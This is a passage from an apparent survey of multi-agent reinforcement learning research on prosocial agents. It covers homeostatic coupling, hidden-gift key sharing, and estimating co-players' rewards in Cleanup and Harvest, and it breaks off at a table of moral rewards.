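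In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that blocked it. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. The losses-only version of *Be Considerate* would count no loss, because the bystander was already trapped at the start. So whether failing to help counts as harm depends on what a researcher compares the outcome to.

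Using empowerment avoids the need to know what the bystander wants, which *Be Considerate* requires but doesn't explain how to learn. But Alamdari and colleagues point out that empowerment may reflect control over things people don't care about. Krakovna and colleagues add that it can stay the same when an agent destroys one option and creates another. For example, a bystander who can no longer reach the exit but can now reach a storeroom may have as much empowerment as before.

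Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of the 110 layouts they used, the assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. That share is far higher than in the main experiment, so these layouts were probably not typical. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Yang and colleagues note that no choice of weights is objectively correct. Equal weights may be hard to justify to a user who obtained the assistant for their own benefit, but the bystander never agreed to be affected by it.

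## Food sharing and key sharing

The learner that returned the key in Craft-World had information about what the other agent needed, a reward that depended on the other agent's outcome, and an easy way to learn how to help. Later experiments separate these conditions. In a food-sharing game, a learner that could see its partner's hunger shared food only when its own reward depended on the partner's state. In a task with one key and two doors, each learner's reward did depend on the other's success, but most algorithms never learned to pass on the key.

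### Reward for returning to a set point

Living bodies keep quantities such as temperature and energy close to a level they need, the set point. This self-regulation is known as homeostasis. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, used it as the only source of reward for learning agents, and extended the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Each agent has an energy level and a drive, D, which grows as its energy moves away from the set point. The reward at each step is the reduction in drive:

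reward = β (D_before − D_after)

Here β sets the scale. A hungry agent gets a positive reward when it eats and a negative one as its energy runs down. If β is 1, the discounted rewards over an endless run add up to

return = D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γ D_2 + γ² D_3 + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D_0, so it gets the highest return by keeping its drive low from then on.

Homeostatic coupling adds the partner's drive to the agent's own:

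D = D_self + w D_partner

Yoshida and Man set w to 0.5. The reward is the reduction in D, so the agent also receives half of any reduction in its partner's drive. This added reward is a consideration term, and w is its care weight.

### Eat or pass

Yoshida and Man modelled their first game on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has an unlimited supply of food and is the only learner. The other, the Partner, can't act. Each has an energy state of High or Low. At every step, a High agent becomes Low with probability 0.1, and a Low agent stays Low until it gets food. The Possessor chooses between eating, which makes its own state High, and passing, which makes the Partner's state High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

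Without coupling, eating is always the Possessor's best choice. If it eats, its next state will be High. If it passes while High, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming Low, and if it passes while Low, it stays Low. Eating is still the best choice when the Possessor can see the Partner's state.

The reward gives the Possessor no incentive to keep the Partner alive just to prolong the episode. No rewards arrive after an episode ends, and the return is the same as if the agent's drive had stayed at its final level forever. A Possessor that is High when the Partner starves therefore loses no reward.

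Coupling changes the best choice in one situation. The table shows the expected drive after one step with a care weight of 0.5, where lower is better. Drive is scaled so that it is 0 when both agents are High, and a Low Possessor adds 1.

| Possessor's state | Partner's state | Eat | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| High | Low | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Low | High | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Low | Low | 0.50 | 1.00 |

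A Possessor that can see both states should pass only when it is High and the Partner is Low. Passing gives the Possessor a 10 per cent chance of spending one step at Low, and the Partner then stays High for ten steps on average. The ratio of expected loss to benefit is 0.1 to 10, so a care weight just above 0.01 would make passing worthwhile. Yoshida and Man tested only a weight of 0.5, about fifty times as large, so their results don't show how little coupling the agents need.

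They trained Possessors under four conditions, with 20 runs of each. They call observation "cognitive empathy" and coupling "affective empathy".

| Condition | Sees Partner's state | Coupled to Partner | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Observation only | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Coupling only | No | Yes | Passed food often |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Passed food when the Partner was Low |

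Episodes stayed short in the first two conditions. In the two conditions with coupling, both agents survived for long periods, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

A Possessor with coupling that cannot see the Partner's state can still estimate when to pass food. Food always makes the Partner High, and the chance that it has since become Low is 10 per cent after one more step and 41 per cent after five. Frequent passing keeps the Partner fed but wastes some turns. When the Possessor could also see the Partner's state, it made more passes to a Low Partner. But Yoshida and Man counted these passes, and the count also depends on how often the Partner was Low. A rate per opportunity would have been better evidence of selectivity.

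### Carrying food and rescuing a partner

In the next version, the Possessor moves along a row of five squares and has to carry food from one end to the Partner, which is trapped at the other. Energy is now a continuous quantity with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each portion of food, and the drive is the square of the energy level.

Each agent needs a portion of food about every 33 steps. The Possessor takes ten steps to deliver one to the Partner and return, and two to collect and eat its own. The Possessor can feed both with time to spare, so helping requires little sacrifice. The hard part is discovering the sequence of picking up food, walking away from the source without eating, and passing the food to the Partner at the far end.

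Possessors learned this sequence only with coupling. Those that couldn't see the Partner's energy fed it at widely varying energy levels. A portion brings the Partner closer to its set point only if its energy is below −0.05. Feeding it above that level wastes time and harms it, because too much energy also raises its drive.

In the last version, two agents move around a two-dimensional field, and both learn using one shared network. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. Random accidents also immobilise agents by cutting their energy to −0.7. Agents lose 0.001 energy per step, so the other agent then has about 300 steps to bring food before the victim reaches −1 and the episode ends. Again, agents learned to rescue each other only with coupling, even though either agent might later need rescue itself.

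### Reading hunger from expressions

In these experiments, the simulation supplied the Partner's exact energy level for observation or coupling. Yoshida and Man then replaced it with an outward expression. A fixed, randomly generated network turned each agent's energy level into five visible numbers, much like a facial expression. The Possessor knew its own energy and could see its own expression, so it could train a second network, the decoder, to infer energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy.

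The table gives the number of steps for which both agents survived in the five-square game, averaged over 20 runs. Some Possessors received the Partner's expression unchanged, and others received the decoder's estimate.

| What the Possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of expression | 356 | 368 |
| Observation of decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
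| Coupling and expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Coupling and decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A Partner that started at its set point and never received food would last 333 steps, so the results in the first two rows are about what we would expect if the Possessor never shared food. When the Possessor had coupling and also observed the Partner, training the decoder more than doubled the Partner's survival time. For coupling alone, the two figures have margins of 558 and 795, so the difference could be due to chance.

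Yoshida and Man did not expect coupling through an untrained decoder to help. The decoder may sometimes have produced a usable signal by chance, which would fit the wide differences between runs. However, they found no such effect in the simpler eat-or-pass game, and they leave the question open.

The decoder works because both agents express hunger in exactly the same way. Empathic DQN relied on a similar assumption when it used an agent's own experience to estimate the value of another agent's position. If the Partner expressed hunger differently, a decoder trained on the Possessor's body could misread it, and coupling would then reward the Possessor for responding to a need the Partner didn't have.

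### What "emergence" means here

Yoshida and Man describe prosocial behaviour as emerging from homeostatic coupling, which they also describe in their 2024 paper as a term in the agent's reward function. Anyone who knows that term and the rules of the game can work out the best policy without a learning experiment. Passing food to a hungry Partner is worthwhile for a coupled Possessor. Observation alone will not lead to helping, because no information about the Partner makes passing better for an uncoupled Possessor.

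The agents had to learn how to help. In the five-square game, no single reward directly encouraged the Possessor to carry food away from its source, so it had to discover the whole sequence by trial and error. It also had to learn when to make the trip. When it could observe the Partner, it could learn to reserve food for a Partner that needed it. The means, timing and selectivity of help emerged in training, but the designer supplied the concern for the Partner. Baker's results show emergence in a stronger sense, because his agents learned to reciprocate without any reward for reciprocity itself.

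Sanyal (2026) takes up this concern in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, noting that prosociality in artificial agents is "easy to trivialize" when the reward already includes another's welfare. He hand-built a controller that plans instead of learning. The partner's distress, multiplied by a coupling strength λ, is added to the controller's own, and the planner scores actions by the internal state it predicts for itself. In a one-step game where the actor starts with 0.55 units of energy and its partner with 0.20, the actor switches from eating food to passing it to the partner at a λ of about 0.91. The actor ends with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19 without coupling, compared with 0.54 and 0.44 with it.

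Sanyal argues that this coupling is more than a renamed reward bonus because it changes the actor's internal state before the planner scores anything. But the score gets worse as the coupled distress rises, and that distress includes the partner's, so the planner still ranks actions partly by their effect on the partner. Working through the internal state matters if the aim is to model how bodies and emotions work, but the designer still chose to make the partner's distress count.

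He also tested a corridor where the actor had to fetch food and carry it to the partner. Helping stopped when he switched off the coupling or gave the actor a false reading of the partner's energy, so the actor needed accurate information as well as a reason to help. A λ of 0.25 was enough for a rescue when both agents used energy slowly, but no value up to 1 was enough when they used it faster. A higher care weight doesn't guarantee help if the situation leaves too little time or energy for it.

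### One key for two doors

In the food-sharing experiments, agents that had a reason to help generally learned to help. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a task in which agents have a reason to help but fail to learn to. They named it the Manitokan task, after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for whoever might need them next.

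Two learning agents move on a 4 by 4 grid that contains one key and a door for each agent. Each agent sees only the nine squares centred on its position. An agent that opens its door gets a reward of 0.5. Once both doors are open, each agent gets a further 1 and the episode ends. An episode lasts at most 150 steps. The first agent to use the key has to drop it so that the other can pick it up.

Key sharing isn't a social dilemma, because an agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key and can only gain by dropping it. Its return is 0.5 if it keeps the key and 1.5 if it drops the key and the other agent uses it in time. The collective reward already makes each agent's return depend on the other's success, so no consideration term is missing.

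Learning to drop the key is difficult because the benefit depends on what the other agent has learned. If q is the probability that the other agent will find the dropped key and open its door in time, dropping it brings an average reward of q. Early in training, when both agents act almost at random, q is close to zero. An agent that drops the key before opening its own door may also lose its own 0.5 reward. It can therefore drop the key many times with no benefit, or at a loss, before a drop increases its reward.

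The recipient also can't easily tell that it has received anything, because an agent that finds the key doesn't know whether the other agent left it there or whether it is the first to hold it. Malenfant and Richards call such an act a hidden gift. The giver gets its reward only after the other agent has found the key, reached its door and opened it. This delay is part of the task, and Hughes and colleagues' inequity penalties stopped helping when they arrived late.

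### Which algorithms failed

Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, training each ten times. All used networks with memory, and several were designed for credit assignment in groups. With every algorithm, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random.

| Algorithm | How it learns | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAVEN | Combines the agents' value estimates into a team estimate | Agents stopped dropping the key, and held on to it or avoided it |
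| COMA | Compares each action with the agent's alternatives | Agents occasionally dropped the key but gained no collective success |
| MAPPO, SAF | Limits the size of each policy update and shares a value network | Agents opened their own doors but almost never dropped the key |
| IPPO | Limits updates in the same way, with separate learners | As one agent dropped the key more, the other dropped it less |
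| Plain policy gradient | Adjusts each agent's policy directly | Agents had some collective success, but less than random agents |

Malenfant and Richards also trained single agents to find a key and open one door. Policy-gradient learners learned to do this, but a deep Q-network never got above 50 per cent, even after an extensive search for better settings. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN extend Q-learning, so they may have failed partly because of the ordinary difficulty of getting from key to door. The failures of MAPPO and IPPO are better evidence about hidden gifts, because those agents did learn to open their own doors.

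Malenfant and Richards retested four algorithms, and telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key did not raise success above the random level in any of them. When each agent was told its own last action, policy-gradient agents opened both doors far more often than random agents. This information, together with the network's memory, let an agent connect an earlier key drop with the collective reward. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed with the same information. Malenfant and Richards suspect that limiting the size of policy updates makes it hard to adapt to a reward that depends on another learner, but they did not establish the cause.

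An action history of one previous action worked well, histories of two or four worked worse, and histories of eight or sixteen worked about as well as one. Putting eight previous actions in random order reduced success almost to zero. The successful agents also depended on the same agent moving first in every episode. Alternating which agent moved first greatly reduced success, and choosing at random almost eliminated it. This casts some doubt on how far the agents had learned a general habit of leaving the key for others.

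### Changing the reward

Malenfant and Richards gave each policy-gradient agent that observed its own last action an extra reward of 1 the first time it dropped the key after opening its door. This removes most of the credit-assignment problem for the giver, because the reward comes immediately after it drops the key, but the recipient still has to find the key and use it. The success rate rose faster than with the original rewards, but the agents still didn't open both doors reliably.

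Penalising an agent for every step it held the key after opening its door seemed instead to make agents avoid the key altogether. An agent that never picks up the key never incurs the penalty, although it also gives up the reward for opening its own door. A penalty for failing to share can thus discourage agents from acquiring anything they might have to share.

Removing either of the original rewards also reduced collective success. With only the individual reward, it disappeared, as expected, since neither agent's reward depended on the other. With only the collective reward, agents still succeeded sometimes, but far less often. The reward for opening a single door gives agents an early reason to learn to use the key, and passing the key on is useless until they can use it. Removing an agent's own reward to make it focus on the group can therefore make the group do worse, even when the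 agents' interests coincide.

### A correction for another learner's changing policy

Even the successful policy-gradient agents varied widely in how often they opened both doors. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the collective part of the return, which depends on a co-player whose policy keeps changing. They split each agent's expected return into an individual part and a collective part, and added a term to the learning update:

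correction = gradient of the collective part / average log-probability of the final action

The gradient is the direction in which to change the policy to increase the collective part. In the first version, the log-probability comes from the other agent's policy, which an agent often can't know. A second version, self-correction, uses the agent's own policy, on the grounds that the best policy is the same for both.

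The derivation treats the average log-probability as the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, but entropy is the negative of that average. The printed formula therefore leaves the correction's sign unclear. The experiments are better evidence for the correction. When Malenfant and Richards reversed the sign of the self-correction term, the agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it.

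The corrected and uncorrected agents trained for up to 26,000 episodes. All of them, including the uncorrected ones, reached a fairly high success rate, so the main benefit of correction was stability. Success varied least with self-correction. Agents trained with LOLA, an earlier method that takes account of how the other agent will learn, eventually reached a similar typical success rate but fluctuated more during training. When only one of the two agents used self-correction, success still varied less, but the pair learned more slowly and performed worse than when both used it.

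Self-correction doesn't require access to the other agent's policy, but the learner must know which of its rewards are collective. The program treats any reward of 1 or more as collective, which works because the designers made individual rewards smaller than that. If individual and collective rewards could be equally large, the learner would need another way to tell them apart.

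## Cooperating without seeing others' rewards

Most of these consideration terms, including Hughes and colleagues' inequity aversion, take co-players' rewards as input. Outside a simulation, an agent can usually see what others do but not what rewards they receive. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, who have no reason to share their cars' objectives with one another. One car can detect that another has braked, but not how heavily the other's software penalizes the delay.

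Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had already raised this objection in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they called the sharing of reward functions an unrealistic assumption. They proposed rewarding an agent for influencing what others do. In one version, the agent predicts how a co-player would have acted if the agent itself had acted differently, and its bonus grows with the difference. Groups with this bonus earned more than ordinary learners in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one Cleanup run, an influential agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so its movements showed the others whether there were apples they could not see. But the bonus rewards influence whether or not it helps the co-player. An agent can also change what a co-player does by getting in its way, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus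 may not always lead to cooperation.

Mohamed and colleagues keep the usual consideration terms. Their only change is that each agent estimates its co-players' rewards from its own experience.

### Estimating others' rewards from one's own

All the agents learn. During training, each agent receives what every co-player observed before and after each step and what action the co-player took, but not its reward. The agent trains a neural network, the reward model, to predict its own reward from its own observations and actions:

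predicted reward = f(observation, action, next observation)

The agent then applies the same model to its co-players' observations and actions. If it has learned that moving onto an apple gives a reward of 1, it will estimate that a co-player that moves onto an apple also gets 1. Mohamed and colleagues call the result a self-referenced estimate. It matches the co-player's actual reward only if both agents get the same reward for the same events. Each agent's observation must also be arranged around that agent, so that an apple one step ahead looks the same to all of them. The agent receives the co-player's real observation, whereas Empathic DQN needed a hand-written swap to put the agent in the other's position.

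An agent that specialises in cleaning may stop seeing apple rewards, and its model could then stop predicting them accurately. Each agent therefore keeps up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and continues to train the model on them. The consideration term stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model is still inaccurate.

Even with a well-trained model of a co-player's rewards, an inequity-averse agent can misjudge inequity when observations don't fully determine those rewards. Suppose the co-player gets 0 or 10 with equal probability and the agent gets 5. The model predicts the average, 5, so the agent sees no gap, although the real gap is always 5.

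The estimates feed into the running sums that Hughes and colleagues introduced, which feed into one of three consideration terms. The first, the benevolent term, adds the others' average running sum, multiplied by a care weight. The second uses a social value orientation to weight the agent's own running sum against the others' average. Unlike McKee and colleagues' version, it has no target angle for the agent to hit. The third is inequity aversion.

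### The look-ahead

Because a running sum leaves out the apples that a cleaner is about to eat, the look-ahead adds an estimate of the future:

assessment of co-player = running sum + k γ V(co-player's next observation)

V is the agent's own value function, applied to the co-player's observation to estimate the return the agent could expect in that position. The factor k puts the two parts on the same scale. A steady reward of r per step gives a running sum of r/(1 − γλ), where λ again sets how fast past rewards fade, but the discounted value of the same reward is r/(1 − γ), so k is (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ).

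Suppose γ is 0.99 and running sums fade by 2.5 per cent a step, which makes k about 0.4. An agent that has just stripped its corner of the field has a running sum of 10 and a position worth 10. A cleaner has a running sum of 0 but a position worth 30. With the look-ahead, the first agent's assessment is about 14.0 and the cleaner's is about 11.9, so the gap shrinks from 10 to about 2. If the two positions were worth the same, the gap would still be 10. The look-ahead therefore helps only when the value function reflects the cleaner's better prospects.

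### Reward or policy update

Mohamed and colleagues tried putting the estimates in two places. The first is the reward, where consideration terms usually go. Putting them there changes both the agent's value function and the actions it learns.

The second is the policy update, where each action gets a score for how much better things went than expected. An agent can calculate a similar score for a co-player's step:

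co-player's score = estimated reward + γ V(next observation) − V(observation)

In practice, the score also includes later steps, with decreasing weight. With the benevolent term, the agent updates its policy using its own score plus the care weight times the average of its co-players' scores. Its reward and value function still don't include its co-players' rewards. Suppose an agent eats the last apple in a patch, which gives it a score of 1 but leaves its co-players worse off, with an average score of −0.5. With a care weight of 3, the combined score is −0.5, and the agent becomes less likely to eat the last apple again. These weights apply to standardized scores, so they cannot be compared with weights on rewards.

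Inequity aversion in the policy update moves some of the weight on an agent's own score to a co-player's score when the agent is ahead of that co-player. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this doesn't lower the agent's return for being ahead, so the agent has no direct reason to give up its lead.

### Three games and separate seeds for tuning

The main experiments used five agents in Escape Room and Cleanup, and seven in Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest. Every agent could see the whole map. The agents learned independently with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and shared no networks. Mohamed and colleagues compared selfish learners, learners that used other agents' true rewards, and learners that instead used estimates, in either the reward or the policy update.

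They tuned each learner on three seeds and ranked the settings by average result minus one standard deviation, to favour those that worked reliably. They did this once for collective return and once for Nash welfare. They then trained the chosen settings from scratch on eight new seeds, without changing their choices afterwards. The results below are from those eight seeds and use the settings chosen for collective return unless noted otherwise. Using new seeds prevents a lucky tuning run from being reported as a result, though three seeds are few for choosing among the 108 candidates in five-agent Cleanup.

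In Escape Room, selfish learners earned about 0. Benevolent agents that used others' true rewards reached the maximum of 17, as did inequity-averse agents that estimated those rewards and included the look-ahead in their own reward. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update averaged 15.7.

Benevolent agents whose reward included estimates of a co-player's reward needed the look-ahead. Without it, they never opened the door, so they never experienced the reward for leaving and could not recognise it when estimating a co-player's reward. Inequity-averse agents succeeded without the look-ahead, possibly because co-players that pull the lever in vain fall behind in reward even while the door is shut.

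Success depended on finding the right combination. Mohamed and colleagues tested 16 self-referenced variants at each group size from two to twelve. At least one variant reached the maximum at every size, but with five or more agents only two or three came within 10 per cent of it.

### Eaters and cleaners

In Cleanup, the learners differed more in how they divided the apples than in how many they produced.

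| Consideration term | Information about others | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Benevolent | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Benevolent | Estimates in reward | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
| Benevolent | Estimates in update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Social value orientation | True rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 65 |
| Social value orientation | Estimates in update | 1,205 | 84 | 210 |
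| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates in reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates in update | 590 | 40 | 102 |

Benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most but split into eaters and cleaners. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, while the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. As with McKee and colleagues' altruists, nothing in the agents' reward discouraged this split. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, found a similar result in a two-player version of Cleanup. Agents trained on the pair's total reward collected many apples but divided them very unequally.

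Hiding the true rewards does not prevent the split. When benevolent agents' rewards included estimates of other agents' rewards, they produced almost as many apples as with the true rewards, and the poorest agent again got nothing. When the estimates were used in the policy update instead, the poorest agent's return rose to 83, although the two poorest agents still did 89 per cent of the cleaning. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from moving the estimates, because Mohamed and colleagues tuned each learner separately, and the care weights and training settings also differed.

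The inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead shared far more evenly. The poorest agent got 252, close to the average of 271. The two poorest did 51 per cent of the cleaning, where an equal split would have given them 40 per cent.

This group also produced more than the inequity-averse agents with true rewards, but the look-ahead may explain the whole advantage. Mohamed and colleagues suggest instead that true rewards make a cleaner seem too far behind the others. The agents with true rewards didn't have the look-ahead, which roughly doubled the return of the group with estimates. Without it, that group therefore produced about 680 apples, fewer than the 964 with true rewards. Giving the look-ahead to agents with true rewards in the same full-view game would have settled the question.

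The best learner also depended on the size of the group. The table shows Nash welfare in Cleanup.

| Learner | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, true rewards | 62 | 70 | 80 |
| Benevolent, estimates in update | 246 | 214 | 199 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 265 | 178 | 41 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in reward, with look-ahead | 211 | 270 | 141 |

With three agents, inequity aversion did best with true rewards. It still reached 229 with estimated rewards in the policy update, an approach that worked poorly in the larger group. The claim that inequity aversion belongs in the reward therefore doesn't hold for every group size.

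With seven agents, inequity-averse agents with true rewards collected 345 apples, compared with 1,069 for agents with estimates and no look-ahead. This large difference is surprising because the estimates closely tracked the true rewards in five-agent Cleanup. Mohamed and colleagues think true rewards make each comparison sharper, but they have not tested this. The tuned weights also differed between the two groups (the penalty for being ahead was 0.03 with true rewards and 0.1 with estimates), and the result with true rewards has a margin of 296. Both could account for much of the difference.

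### Where true rewards produced more

True rewards had a clear advantage in Commons Harvest. The last column shows the average step at which agents ate an apple. Later steps mean the apples lasted longer.

| Learner | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 28 | 30 | 46 |
| Selfish, own reward rescaled | 302 | 31 | 42 | 108 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 1 | 6 | 195 |
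| Social value orientation, true rewards | 744 | 3 | 27 | 349 |
| Benevolent, estimates in update | 416 | 9 | 36 | 195 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in reward, with look-ahead | 271 | 0.3 | 15 | 77 |

The estimates were poorest in this game. The reward model used image features that the policy network had learned for choosing actions, and the penalty of 50 for being hit by the beam dominated its training. Still, benevolent agents that used the estimates in their policy updates earned nearly twice the return of selfish agents. Mohamed and colleagues explain that stripping a patch immediately lowers the co-players' scores, so the agent can learn from the damage before anyone goes without apples. This resembles the early warning that Hughes and colleagues attributed to inequity aversion.

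With true rewards, one benevolent agent got about 560 of the group's total of 657. Nash welfare was higher with estimated rewards, but it was highest for agents that ignored others. Mohamed and colleagues included these agents to check whether changing the size of an agent's own reward could improve results by itself. This change accounted for almost half of the gain in collective return from 211 to 416, so some of that gain may have nothing to do with concern for others.

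The worst result in Commons Harvest, a collective return of −1,935 for inequity-averse agents with true rewards, is a poor guide to a typical run. Its margin of 4,576 is what we would expect if one run ended near −15,500 and the other seven near zero. Benevolent agents that used estimated rewards had a similar average, −1,604, and a similar margin. An occasional beam war seems to be a risk whether agents use true or estimated rewards.

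### Taking turns at the lever

Every group that reached the maximum in Escape Room had fixed roles. In every episode, the same two agents left and received 10 each, while the same three pulled the lever and lost 1 each. Fixed roles also appeared in the runs that Yang and colleagues examined, but there the agents that left could reward the others for pulling the lever.

To spread the burden without payments, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger, a running average of every agent's estimated return over roughly the last 100 episodes. An agent that has been ahead learns from a reduced reward:

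adjusted reward = reward − κ × lead × reward, if the reward is positive

The lead runs from 0 to 1, and κ sets the adjustment's strength. With κ at 1 and a lead of 0.5, leaving through the door is worth 5 instead of 10. The adjustment has to start after the group has learned to open the door, because otherwise it reduces the reward for the first successes and cooperation never starts.

With the ledger, inequity-averse agents shared the lever role in all eight runs. The poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, while the group's return fell from 17 to 13.1, or by about a quarter. The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step with probability 0.35, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three of five do so is

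10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18

which matches how often it happened. In the other episodes, too few agents pulled and the door stayed shut, or too many pulled and lost 1 unnecessarily. Replacing the private ledgers with a shared ledger of true returns made almost no difference in a test with benevolent agents. The agents already had a fair idea of who had paid in the past, but they had no way to agree on who should pay next.

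### Seeing only part of the map

In another set of experiments, each agent in Cleanup and Commons Harvest saw only a 15 by 15 window around itself. Mohamed and colleagues retuned the learners and trained them for longer.

Benevolent agents that used estimates of others' rewards in the policy update still produced about 1,280 apples in Cleanup. When their networks had memory, they produced 1,725 and reached a Nash welfare of 224, the highest of any learner. Agents with memory that used the true rewards produced 2,196, but the poorest agent again got nothing.

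The inequity-averse agents that had shared well when they had a full view collected no apples with a partial view. Their reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The main problem was the look-ahead, in which an agent had to use its value function to judge a co-player's position from a view of the map that it might never have encountered. Errors in these values could put the agent far ahead in its own estimates, which would discourage it from eating.

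Two tests support this explanation. Adding the look-ahead to inequity-averse agents with true rewards reduced their harvest from 573 apples to zero. Removing it from the agents with estimates raised their harvest from zero to only 111. The agents with estimates kept the weights chosen for use with the look-ahead. Those weights may have been too strong without it, so we can't tell how much of the remaining shortfall came from the estimates.

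Memory did not always help. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with memory for twice as long, and only benevolent agents given others' true rewards kept improving. With the fairer of their two settings, these agents left their poorest member better off than any group given estimates of those rewards did.

### Agents that value apples differently

Self-reference can't recover a co-player's reward if the two agents value the same event differently. To test this, Mohamed and colleagues doubled the value of an apple for two of the five agents in Cleanup. Each agent then estimates that everyone gets the same reward per apple as it does, whether that is 1 or 2.

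The estimates were still useful. The poorest benevolent agent averaged 101 with estimates and 1 with true rewards. For inequity-averse agents, the figures were 224 and 117. But no group accounted for the difference in value when dividing the apples, even when agents could see the true rewards. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others, so they earned about twice the return.

The right split of the apples depends on the agents' preference. To maximise the total reward, the two high-value agents should eat all the apples. To equalise rewards, each high-value agent should eat half as many as each other agent, which is an eighth of the harvest instead of a fifth. Even the agents with true rewards did neither, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the wrong estimates would hurt agents that normally act on differences in value.

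In Demir and colleagues' Harvest experiment, agents reacted to such a difference, and the low earners stopped moving. Self-reference might have prevented this, because each agent would have compared only the number of apples. However, it would also hide the difference from an agent that should respond to it.

Both experiments changed only how much the same event was worth. If one agent collects apples and another repairs fences, a model trained on apples can't estimate what a repaired fence is worth. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its own reward model and correct it by watching others' choices.

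### What agents still have to observe

Self-referenced agents need every co-player's observations and actions during training, but afterwards each policy acts only on its own observation. Mohamed and colleagues describe the training data as information an agent could obtain by watching. That is reasonable when everyone can see the whole map. But when each agent sees only a 15 by 15 window, it also receives what a co-player saw through a different window, even if the two are far apart. A car trained this way would need another car's camera feed, which that car's manufacturer may be as unwilling to share as the rewards. Kong and colleagues' LASE agents need less of this information because they learn to reconstruct a co-player's view from their own, though they still need to know its actions.

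The amount of computation also grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, because each agent has to run its reward model and value function on every co-player's experience.

### Protection against selfish co-players

All the agents in each of Mohamed and colleagues' groups used the same kind of learner, so the experiments don't show how self-referenced agents would fare with a selfish co-player. Morri and colleagues' separate method gives some indication. It is for two players, and it also lets an agent cooperate without seeing the other's reward. The agent predicts how its co-player will respond to each of its possible actions. It then adds two estimates from its own Q-function, one for its actual role and one with the two actions exchanged:

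cooperative value = Q(own action, other's action) + α Q(other's predicted action, own action)

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and α set to 1, an agent that expects its co-player to defect values cooperating at 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting at 1 + 1 = 2. It therefore cooperates with a defector, just as an agent that adds the other's true reward would. When Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a selfish PPO learner, it earned 0.7 per round and the selfish learner earned 3.7.

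To protect the agent, they also trained a defecting policy, which subtracts the second estimate instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating and tallies how much worse off its co-player's actions leave it than it expected. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again. With this rule, the pair earned 5.99 per round out of a possible 6, while two selfish learners earned 2. The selfish learner was still learning, so it could discover that cooperating earned more reward.

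The rule was less useful in the small version of Cleanup, where the agent retaliated by firing a beam that removed the other player for five rounds. The pair scored 16 with the rule and 18 when the agent always cooperated, compared with 14 for two selfish learners. The margins of error are as large as 5, so the order is uncertain. Retaliation also has a drawback that it doesn't have in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a removed player can't clean the river.

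## Language-model agents trained on moral or shared rewards

Most of the learners described so far began with no knowledge of the world. A language model has already learned a lot from human writing, including about fairness, before anyone rewards it for cooperating. This knowledge doesn't guarantee considerate behaviour. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games with a moral setting, and found that they often failed to act morally when doing so reduced their own payoff. One way to change this is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, using rewards like those that earlier experiments gave to simple learners.

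### Moral rewards for simple learners

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) turned several moral theories into rewards for Q-learning agents. Two learning agents played 10,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a Volunteer's Dilemma (another name for Chicken). Each agent saw only what both had done in the previous round.

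| Type of agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff plus the other's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
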